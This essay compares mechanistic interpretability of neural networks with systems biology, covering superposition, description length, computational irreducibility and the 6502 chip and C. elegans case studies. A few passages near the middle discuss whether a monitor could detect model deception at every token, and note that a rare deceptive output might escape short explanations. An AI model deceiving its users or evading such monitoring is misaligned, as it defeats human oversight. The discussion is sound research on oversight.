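# Is Size What Makes Trained Networks Hard to Understand? Lessons from Systems Biology

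## Cells and trained networks as things to be explained

Systems biology is the study of how the molecules in a living cell work together, with mathematics and computer models among its main tools. It took its present form in the late 1990s, when fast DNA sequencing and automated measurement gave biologists more data on molecular interactions than they could interpret unaided. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar aim. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Nobody designed a bacterium, and although engineers write the procedure that trains a language model, the procedure finds the billions of numbers inside it. Researchers in both fields therefore have to ask whether people can understand a system that nobody designed to be understandable.

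John Wentworth (2019), in *Book Review: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, recounts a talk that gave the pessimistic answer. A synthetic biologist had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly mutates candidate designs and keeps the best. The biologist printed the circuit and asked an electrical engineering colleague to work out what it did. The engineer refused, "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans". The biologist saw this as the root problem of biology as a whole, arguing that because evolution wires things together by random mutation, biologists can list the pieces and simulate the whole but have no reason to expect any deeper understanding.

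Uri Alon, a systems biologist at the Weizmann Institute, takes the opposite view. In the textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, Alon grants that cells did not evolve to be comprehensible but argues that they "contain an inherent simplicity", because random tinkering keeps arriving at the same small set of circuit elements. Alon (2007) had already made a testable version of this claim in *Network motifs*, which reports that the same few wiring patterns turn up in the gene networks of organisms from bacteria to humans.

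Wentworth used to agree with the engineer about both organisms and deep neural networks, and credits the change of mind to two arguments in Alon's book. The statistical argument is that some small patterns are far more common in real gene networks than in random ones. The functional argument is that many of a cell's jobs have to come out right despite constant molecular noise. For several of those jobs, only a handful of designs succeed, and cells use those designs. The functional argument applies better to neural networks because it depends on the job and hardly at all on the biology. But the review contains no measurements of a neural network, so its thesis is a prediction when applied to them.

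Alon's evidence also has a selection problem, because a textbook of design principles naturally collects the circuits that biologists have managed to understand. When Ghatak, King and colleagues (2019) searched the databases for the best-studied bacterium in *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, they found no experimental evidence of function for 1,600 of its 4,623 genes. An unexplained gene may still have a simple explanation.

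### A bacterium's control network

That bacterium, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), lives in the gut and has about 4,500 genes that code for proteins. To use a gene, the cell copies it into RNA and then builds a protein from the copy. Making proteins takes a lot of energy and material, and the cell needs different ones in different surroundings. For example, it makes the proteins for digesting lactose only when there is plenty of lactose and not much glucose.

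Much of this switching is done by transcription factors, proteins that raise or lower the rate at which certain genes are read. *E. coli* has about 300 of them. *Predicting input signals of transcription factors in Escherichia coli* (Trouillon, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual mechanism, in which a small molecule binds to the factor and changes its shape, so that it binds DNA more tightly or more loosely. Crp, the factor with the most known target genes (over 600), responds to a molecule called cyclic AMP. Wentworth, following Alon, treats the activity of all 300 factors as the cell's internal model of its environment. Many kinds of hardship produce the same "starving" signal, and many kinds of injury produce the same "damaged DNA" signal, so a few hundred quantities can regulate several thousand genes.

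Biologists draw this as a network. Each node is a gene, together with the protein it codes for. An arrow from one gene to another means that the first gene's protein is a transcription factor that changes how fast the cell reads the second, and a sign on the arrow shows whether it speeds up or slows down the reading. The standard collection of such arrows for *E. coli* is RegulonDB, whose curators have been extracting them from publications for some 30 years. RegulonDB includes an arrow only if experiments show both that the factor binds near the start of the gene and that the gene's activity depends on whether the factor is present (Lara, Gama-Castro and colleagues, 2024, *Flexible gold standards for transcription factor regulatory interactions in Escherichia coli K-12*). Binding alone is not enough, since many binding sites have no known effect. By this standard the database held 5,446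 interactions in 2024, and the curators rated 3,912 of them reliable.

The arrows in the drawing don't show how strong an effect is or how quickly it happens. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley point out in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation* that such a network pools all measured interactions, though they need not all be active at the same time or in the same part of the cell. The nodes also involve some choice. *Complexity reduction by symmetry* (2025) merges genes that the cell always reads together into one node, and leaves out most of the genome because most genes regulate nothing. The map is also incomplete. *Auxotrophic and prototrophic conditional genetic networks reveal the rewiring of transcription factors* (2022) counts 304 candidate transcription factor genes and describes the regulation mechanisms of more than half of them as unclear. According to Trouillon and colleagues,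 biologists know the molecule for about 40% of the factors that probably sense small molecules directly.

### A trained network

A neural network is a great deal of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and puts out a single number, in one common design

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The w's are the weights, which set how strongly each input pushes the output up or down. Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to make the network's final output less wrong. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of these adjustable numbers.

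Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Layers of neurons process the information at each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier position, then copies information from them in those proportions. In a sentence that begins with "Dallas", a head could copy information about the city to the position of the last word, where the model predicts the next token.

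Researchers who study trained networks have what a biologist might envy, a complete and exact wiring diagram in which they can record or change any number. But the diagram doesn't show what its nodes are for. A node in the *E. coli* network is a molecule that a biologist can purify and test, whereas a neuron in a trained network is identified only by its position in the network.

Sometimes a neuron does have a clear job. Several image models, for instance, contain neurons that respond to curves. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with a clear job seem to be rare in language models. Far more often a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

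Researchers therefore look for features instead. If a layer has n neurons, its activity at any moment is a point in an n-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that represents something identifiable. When several features are active at once, the activity is their weighted sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is a feature's direction and each x is its strength. A single neuron is one direction among infinitely many. It is harder to say which directions count as features. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this definition is slightly circular.

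The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading them over overlapping directions. At most n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

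Packing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on the other two. The network's final step turns negative values into zero, which removes the negative errors, but the network still has to tolerate or filter the positive ones. The interference is manageable if features are seldom active together. With five independent features, two or more are active together on about 26% of inputs if each is absent 80% of the time, but on only 8% if each is absent 90% of the time. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and researchers still dispute how far large models depend on superposition.

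If features do overlap in this way, researchers need a method to separate them. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few active features from a very large dictionary. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and the use of many entries at once. Researchers then label each entry by reading the texts on which it is active. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the method worked on models with billions of parameters. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that the same model yields coarser or finer features depending on the experimenter's settings, with no principled way to choose between them. They doubt that a single true decomposition exists.

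The last term, circuit, means a set of connected parts, in a cell or a model, that carries out an identifiable computation. The parts are genes and proteins in a cell, and may be neurons, attention heads or features in a model.

### What a usable explanation has to do

An explanation of either system is usable if it predicts what will happen when someone intervenes on the system, is much shorter than the system, and holds in conditions other than those in which researchers found it. Meeting one or two of these criteria is easy. GPT-3's full set of weights would predict the result of any intervention under any conditions, given a computer to run them on, but it is exactly as long as the thing it explains. "The model predicts the next token" is short and true in all conditions, but it doesn't predict what would change if a given layer were missing.

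Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example of the first test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their tracing method suggested two internal steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. If so, replacing the middle step should change the answer. When they suppressed the group of features for Texas and switched on a group for California, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups and their labels before measuring any effects, so the result is hard to dismiss as an explanation made up afterwards.

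The same work is weaker on the other two tests. A tracing diagram describes what the model did with one sentence, and it can be intricate even after pruning. Lindsey and colleagues judge that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text from the internet, is an example for the third test. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this. Researchers who examined the model's neurons found some that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes the mistake easy to predict, for apples or anything else.

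People who only want to control a system don't need a full explanation of it. Brigandt and colleagues describe a model of how plants make lignin, the substance that stiffens cell walls and hinders biofuel production. Many of the model's numbers are estimates, and it may well not explain how the pathway works, but it reliably shows which components to alter to get less lignin. It therefore passes the first test, at least for one kind of intervention.

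### Mechanisms and design principles

Explanations that pass can still differ in kind. Brigandt and colleagues distinguish explanation by mechanism, which shows how particular parts produce a behaviour, from explanation by design principle, which shows why any system with that behaviour must have a certain organisation. Their main example is how *E. coli* steers.

The bacterium swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a new random direction. If a repellent appears in the water, the rate of tumbling changes but soon returns to exactly its earlier level, even though the repellent is still there. This perfect adaptation keeps the receptors sensitive to the next change. The mechanistic explanation lists receptors in the membrane, six Che proteins, the motor that turns the tail filaments, and a feedback loop from inside the cell to the receptors.

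The design explanation mentions no molecules. Let y be the system's output, y₀ its resting level, and z some stored quantity that pushes y down as it grows. Suppose that z accumulates the error:

dz/dt = y − y₀.

When the system settles, z has stopped changing, so the left side is zero and y equals y₀. This result does not depend on the level of repellent, so adaptation is exact at any level. Engineers call this integral feedback control. Yi and colleagues proved in 2000 that perfect adaptation requires some form of integral feedback, at least in linear systems.

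A design principle such as integral feedback takes one line to state and applies equally to calcium levels in mammals and pressure in yeast cells, but a biologist can't use it to work out which Che protein to delete to stop a bacterium adapting. That requires the list of parts, which covers only *E. coli*. Wentworth's hopes rest mostly on design principles, on the argument that few designs can do a hard enough job. With a theorem like Yi's for trained networks, researchers would know what to look for before they examined a model, and the theorem would still hold for the next one.

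### Borrowing the biologists' strategies

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) make the fullest case for studying AI systems as biologists study organisms, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They are responding to the usual methods of explainable AI, which answer one narrow question at a time, such as which parts of an input mattered most for a single decision. They argue that people will not learn how the system works as a whole however many of these answers they collect, and so cannot anticipate what it will do with inputs unlike any it has processed.

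The alternative is a set of strategies that the life sciences have long used. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into simpler sub-functions. Localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. Recomposition puts the parts back together to see whether they produce the behaviour.

Their worked example is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in detail. The researchers first generated the image that most activated each neuron in the early layers, then sorted the neurons into families by what those images showed. Some neurons appeared to detect curves. The researchers traced the connections back towards the input and found that simple edge filters feed into detectors of short lines, which feed into detectors of lines and slight curves, which feed into the curve detectors. To test whether the neurons were only responding to a few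 familiar curved objects, the researchers tried artificial curves with different fills and colours, and the responses stayed the same. Finally, one of them used the explanation to set the weights of a fresh network by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its description takes a few sentences.

The result does about as well on all three tests as one could ask, but the case is favourable because neurons with one clear job are common in the early layers of InceptionV1. Kästner and Crook present it as a proof of principle and reply to several objections. The first is that 175 billion parameters are too many to understand. They reply that nobody has to inspect them one by one, because patterns recur and each recurrence reduces what is left to explain. Another is that humans lack the right concepts for what goes on inside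 a model, to which they reply that sciences invent concepts all the time. A critic might also say that biologists do not understand the brain either, but they point out that researchers have complete access to an artificial network. The first reply matters most and is the least certain, since it assumes that large models are as repetitive as the early layers of an image classifier.

Localisation also requires that a part does roughly the same job whatever the rest of the system is doing. Brigandt and colleagues report that biologists disagree about whether this is true of cells. Researchers who study recurring circuits often assume it is, while many systems biologists think that functions are spread across large networks and that no part's role can be identified by studying it in isolation.

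## What it would mean for size to be the barrier

People who call a trained network too big to understand can mean at least five things. They may mean that it has too many parts to describe, that its parts affect one another so densely that nobody can describe them one at a time, that its behaviour has no short description, or that each part's role changes with what the rest of the network is doing. Or the network may only look complicated because people are describing it in the wrong variables. Only the number of parts is a matter of size as such, and rough arithmetic shows how differently the five behave.

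### Counting words

Suppose a network has a million neurons, and each has one job that takes 20 words to describe. The whole description would be 20 million words long. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would finish it in eight months. A network ten times larger would need a description ten times longer. More staff or more automation can handle work that grows in proportion to size.

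Descriptions of interactions can take far longer to read. A million neurons form 1,000,000 × 999,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 500 billion. If most pairs matter and each takes 20 words to describe, the description is 10 trillion words long, and the same reader needs more than 300,000 years. A network ten times larger has about a hundred times as many pairs. But if each neuron strongly affects only ten others, there are ten million links to describe. Reading about those takes less than seven years, and the reading time is again proportional to the network's size.

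The known control network of *E. coli* looks sparse. About 300 transcription factors could each regulate any of about 4,500 genes, which makes 1.35 million possible links. The RegulonDB curators have evidence for 5,446 of them, or 0.4%. Their map is incomplete, but even ten times as many links would be only 4% of those possible.

Even a tiny network can need a very long description if its neurons' jobs depend on context. Suppose a network has 20 neurons that are each either on or off, and each one's job depends on the exact state of the other 19. Those 19 neurons have 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible states, so in the worst case the network needs more than ten million job descriptions. At 20 words each, that is about ten times as long as the description of a million neurons with fixed jobs. Researchers found a milder case in 2021 in BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards.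 Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recount in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the sentences that most activated one neuron followed a compelling pattern, but with a different set of texts the pattern vanished and the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

A bad choice of variables can make a simple network look dense. Suppose the activity of a thousand neurons rises and falls with the brightness of an image. Someone who studies the neurons one by one has a thousand of them to describe and 499,500 correlated pairs to account for, when one sentence about brightness would be enough. Superposition has a similar effect in models that rely on it, because it represents features that each have one meaning using neurons that each have several.

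### The shortest program

Whether a behaviour has a short description is a question with an exact form. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses the standard definition of description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. For a function g,

K(g) = the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs g(x) for every input x.

Switching to another programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount. No general method can compute K, but the length of any program that reproduces the behaviour is an upper limit on it.

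Description length depends much more on regularity than on the number of parts. A million copies of one circuit take hardly more bits to describe than a single copy. A table that gives a yes or no for every combination of 30 switches has about a billion entries, and if they are set by coin tosses, the table almost certainly can't be shortened, because there are far fewer short programs than possible tables. Fewer than one in a thousand tables of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the table itself.

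In the discussion under the book review, Wentworth used description length to restate the pessimistic view of biology. The shortest program that reproduces an organism's behaviour might be too long to fit in a human brain. If people printed it, it would look like thousands of pages of random noise, because nobody could shorten it any further. Wentworth called this version of the argument simple but not particularly useful. Its conclusion depends on the shortest program being very long, and nobody knows how long it is for a cell or a language model.

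A model's full weights already describe it with perfect accuracy, so interpretability researchers look for short descriptions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest description of the data is the best one. But shortness doesn't guarantee understanding. A pseudorandom number generator can be a few lines long, yet its output looks like noise to anyone who doesn't have those lines. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) therefore splits the length of an explanation into two parts, one for stating its structure and another, which depends on the reader, for interpreting its components.

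Researchers also have to choose what to describe. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) want a short description of a network's computation. They settle for a short description of the parameters the network uses on each input, because nobody has a good general measure of how simple a computation is.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott combine several of these meanings in one argument against mechanistic interpretability. They argue that complex systems do not reduce to simple mechanisms, that a terabyte of weights will not compress into a paragraph, and that any compression loses the unusual cases that matter most for safety. They conclude that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources and that people planning for AI safety should assume the field will fail.

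Hendrycks and Hiscott describe complex systems as having "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components", and compare AI models with the weather, organisms and minds. They note that meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere. Meteorologists can still forecast the weather using quantities such as pressure, temperature and wind, so the comparison supports looking for better variables. Hendrycks and Hiscott would partly agree, since they recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. They also mention that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that not all the weak connections matter, at least for ordinary behaviour.

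Researchers can start to measure how dense the connections are. Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces, and trained the split so that as few pieces as possible would matter for any one token. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at each position in the text. Those 205 pieces form about 21,000 pairs, compared with 50 million for all 10,000.

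The method rewards low counts, though, so the figure means little unless the model still works with the other pieces switched off. With them off, the model still wrote broadly similar text, but its average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after only about 12% of its training.

The terabyte argument sets a very high standard by requiring a description that fits in a paragraph, which nobody expects of cell biology. A paragraph is about a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. The 20-million-word description would take up roughly 120 megabytes, which is far too long for a paragraph but still 8,000 times shorter than the weights.

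Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better reason for doubt. They argue that if a very short explanation were possible, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further and argues that the valuable part of a model is the part nobody can explain, though it grants that local explanations are worth having.

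These arguments count against an explanation that could replace the model, but most explanations don't have to do that. "Names in alphabetical order, each with a number" explains how a telephone directory works, even though nobody could use that description to call someone. If much of a language model's terabyte consists of stored facts, an explanation can cover how the model stores and retrieves them without listing them all. It is unclear how much of a large model is like a directory.

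The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, much of a model's complexity goes into situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those situations. Rao proves a formal version of this point, showing that if an explanation g is simpler than a model f by more than a fixed constant, then g and f must give different outputs for at least one input. If g matched f on every input, g's program would also be a program for f, so f could not have the longer description.

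But the theorem guarantees only a single mismatch, which might not matter, and it applies to a network of 50 neurons as well as to one with a trillion parameters. The 12% figure is more worrying in practice. Measured by average error, the short description of that small model was only as accurate as the model itself had been after the first 12% of its training.

### One question at a time

Many researchers would reply that they only need to answer a particular question about a model, not explain the whole model. For example, one sentence can describe the two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, however large the model is. Rao shows that, for explanations of a given length, the average error near a single input is no greater than the worst error of an explanation that must cover every input.

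*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests why this might work for questions about safety. An engineer can check that a bridge is stable without knowing how the crystals in its steel vibrate, because small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. If deception is a large-scale behaviour in the same sense, a monitor could check for it at every token without explaining every neuron. The essay calls this plausible but gives it less than even odds.

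Rare cases are a difficulty here too, because some short questions, such as whether a model would ever deceive its users, are about every input. If a model handles a billion requests a day, an explanation that is right about all but one in a million is wrong a thousand times a day.

Short explanations of single inputs may also fail to combine into a useful explanation of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing, for every training example, a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that example and plays no part in any other. Each explanation is then as short as possible, but together they form a lookup table, which is useless for predicting what the model will do with a new input. To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay nearly the same when they switch off any combination of the components that are supposedly unimportant for a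 given input.

Their own result meets this requirement only in part. When a program searched for the most damaging combination, the one it found after 20 rounds did limited harm, but the one it found after 320 completely changed the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is necessary, because in the theoretical case they consider, the neglected pieces matter only in exponentially rare circumstances. Dropping those pieces makes the description much shorter and keeps it accurate for almost every purpose. The shorter description is reasonable for understanding a model in general but poorly suited to ruling out a rare disaster, which could occur in the very circumstances it leaves out.

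A short explanation can predict rare behaviour if most of it comes from common mechanisms in unusual combinations. CLIP's mistake about the labelled apple and *E. coli*'s exact adaptation to an unfamiliar level of repellent both follow from mechanisms that also operate in ordinary cases. But if a model has learned a separate exception for each unusual case, a short explanation will miss those exceptions, as Hendrycks and Hiscott fear.

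### Systems that can only be run

A more radical claim is that some systems cannot be summarised, only run. A system is computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through every step. The Earth's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate its position far in the future without working through the years in between.

Irreducibility differs from description length, because a very short program can take a very long time to run. The usual examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value based on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, and is irreducible.

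The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who developed the idea, extends it to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*. He argues from experiments on very small systems that training finds complicated computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building structured mechanisms. On this view, people will be able to explain parts of what a trained system does but will find no "general narrative explanation" of it. Peter Park concluded in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) that the most efficient way to predict how a complex AI will behave in an environment is, in general, to run it there.

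Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how much irreducibility rules out. They tried to replace each of the 256 rules with a coarser one that follows blocks of cells and ignores some of the detail, and succeeded for 240. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups then exactly obey rule 128, under which solid blocks of 1s shrink steadily until they vanish. So anyone can predict what will happen to the large blocks without following the apparent noise around them.

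However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. For rule 110, which has been proved irreducible, the only predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial. It tracks a single five-cell pattern that the rule never produces, so it predicts only that the pattern won't appear after the start. They found no simplified version of sixteen other rules, and could not tell whether this was because they lacked computing power or for some deeper reason. Their experiments show that an irreducible system can have predictable aspects, but not that these will be the ones people care about.

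Readers of *The limited upside of interpretability* made a similar point about AI. Erik noted that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Beth observed that people predict one another quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed, but doubted that researchers could infer a system's goals from its internals reliably enough to trust the answer in untested conditions.

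A third reader objected that calling a system irreducible treats a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. Every science except fundamental physics relies on simplified models, and these predict what happens under new conditions well in chemistry and badly in ecology. Trained networks are as complicated as an ecosystem, but experiments on them are as repeatable as those in chemistry, so it is hard to guess which field they will resemble.

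### How size could still matter

Even if the work of explaining a network grows only in proportion to its size, it can still take too long. The person with the 20-million-word description only had to read it, but someone must first find the right 20 words for each neuron and check them. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took months of intensive work on one task. Bushnaq and colleagues worked with a model a thousand times smaller and still traced only a few of its behaviours by hand. Developers release new models every few months, so an explanation that takes years may come too late even if every step is feasible.

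Size may also make the other difficulties worse. The assumption that each neuron has ten strong partners kept the amount of work down, but the number of partners might grow with the network. If each neuron strongly affects 1% of the others, a network of a thousand neurons has about ten partners per neuron and 10,000 links in all, while a network of a million has 10,000 partners per neuron and 10 billion links. The work grows a millionfold when the network grows a thousandfold. A single measurement on a small model, such as the 205 pieces per position, cannot rule this out, because it doesn't show how the number changes as models grow.

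Ecologists whom Park quotes in *The limited upside of interpretability* describe a related problem. A gas has so many molecules, mixed so evenly, that temperature and pressure describe it well. An engineer can follow every part of a simple machine. Many ecosystems lie in between. They have too many organisms to follow individually, but which ones are neighbours matters too much for averages to work well. A network could likewise become too large to describe part by part without becoming uniform enough for averages.

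In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes the view these worries lead to, that faithful explanations become more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless. Potts replies, in an argument similar to Kästner and Crook's about the brain, that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because people built them, and that biologists have not given up on organisms. This is a good answer to the worry about labour, since complete access to a model makes experiments faster. But the worry about length remains, because that access doesn't make a faithful explanation shorter.

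The best version of the view that size matters is therefore that, as networks grow, the partners per neuron, contexts and exceptions may multiply faster than researchers can describe them. If that is the main obstacle, networks small enough to have few of each should be easy to explain.

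## Small systems that resist explanation

Researchers have tried to explain several systems with far fewer parts than a language model. The most useful attempt was on a computer chip, because engineers had designed the chip and already knew how it worked.

### A chip with a known design

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I computer, and a near-identical version ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do its computing, and the wiring between them. A simulation built from this map is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the simulated chip as a brain and the three games as its behaviours, and applied the standard analyses of neuroscience.

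One of these was the lesion study, in which researchers destroy a part and observe what stops working. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 of the transistors and stopped all three games for another 1,560. It stopped two games for 200 transistors and only one game for 186. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game fails if it uses the broken part. A neuroscientist might conclude that some of the 186 are Donkey Kong transistors, but that would mistake a general-purpose part for one specific to the game. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

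The other analyses misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, but the five that Jonas and Kording looked at closely have no direct role in setting brightness. A program that grouped transistors by their wiring found several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers in use) affect the accumulator, where results build up, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

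Jonas and Kording also compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six summary signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real and important, but knowing about them hardly helps explain how the chip processes information.

The explanation they were looking for is short, and students routinely learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, stores the result if necessary, and moves on to the next instruction. This explanation describes registers and adders, each made of many transistors, rather than individual transistors. So the obstacle was the choice of variables, and the experiments made it worse because each game uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have revealed more if the chip had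 been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

They warn against generalising too readily from a chip to a brain, because the brain evolved and its neurons have far more inputs than a transistor. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is deterministic, and they could record or break any part of it. A fairer objection is that they only tested standard methods, and a determined investigator would have followed up the odd results with new experiments.

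In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked, "Can a biologist fix a radio?" Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells the argument. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. A biologist would get a hundred radios, remove a transistor from each, record the strange noises they made, and end up with a diagram of boxes and arrows from which nobody could build a radio. Brown extends the story to a computer. Imaginary neuroscientists compare 25 working machines with 25 that have broken disk controllers. They learn to diagnose the fault from patterns of activity but still have no idea how a computer works.

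In Brown's version, the engineer understands the radio once the circuit diagram is finished. Jonas and Kording started with a finished diagram and did not come close to understanding the system it described. Radio engineers can read a circuit diagram because they already know what an amplifier looks like and what a radio is supposed to do.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. According to *From small brains to smart machines*, the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal each other. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the original diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly, but more complete diagrams are now available.

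The diagram does predict some things. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) divides an updated version of it into ten groups of densely connected neurons, which correspond to broad categories of behaviour. But it also reports that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested the diagram more directly. They engineered worms so that a pulse of light activated a chosen neuron and a fluorescent protein showed how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, either directly or through neurons in between.

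Pairs with a direct connection in the diagram were more likely to respond. But for a large fraction of directly connected pairs, a strict statistical test ruled out a meaningful response. Randi and colleagues also used the diagram to build a simulation that included every indirect route. Pairs for which it predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly, but over all pairs, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

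One reason is that the diagram doesn't show what effect each connection has. The neuron AFD, for example, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY but excites it overall, because it also releases a second kind of signal. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs of the simulation's connections to the measurements, without adding new connections. The predictions improved but were still poor.

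Neurons also release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no connection with. When Randi and colleagues activated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded that, according to the diagram, should not have. In mutant worms that cannot release many of these molecules properly, the responses were weaker or absent. Responses also varied between trials, sometimes switching between excitation and inhibition. The worm's current state and recent history are among the likely causes.

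The engineered worms were much less active than normal ones, and the researchers held them still during the recordings, so signals may travel differently in a healthy, moving worm. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing and strength, but these can't explain why so many directly connected pairs failed to respond.

Newer work still finds a gap between the worm's measured neural activity and simulations of its wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* compares six groups of neurons identified from measured signals with groups from a simulation of the wiring. The two sets of groups differ meaningfully, although the comparison is imperfect because the data cover different neurons. Models of smaller parts of the worm look more promising. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control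 movement and finds a built-in bias towards crawling forwards.

The worm's biologists could count its neurons, but they lacked information about the connections they had mapped and about signals that travel outside those connections.

### A cell with as few genes as possible

In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute published JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium from which they had removed almost every gene it could live without. It had 473 genes, about a tenth as many as *E. coli*, and nobody knew what 149 of them did. By 2022, biologists working on JCVI-syn3A, a close relative with a few genes restored, estimated that about 90 of its 452 protein-coding genes had no clear function. The counts cover slightly different genes, but the unexplained share fell from nearly a third to about a fifth.

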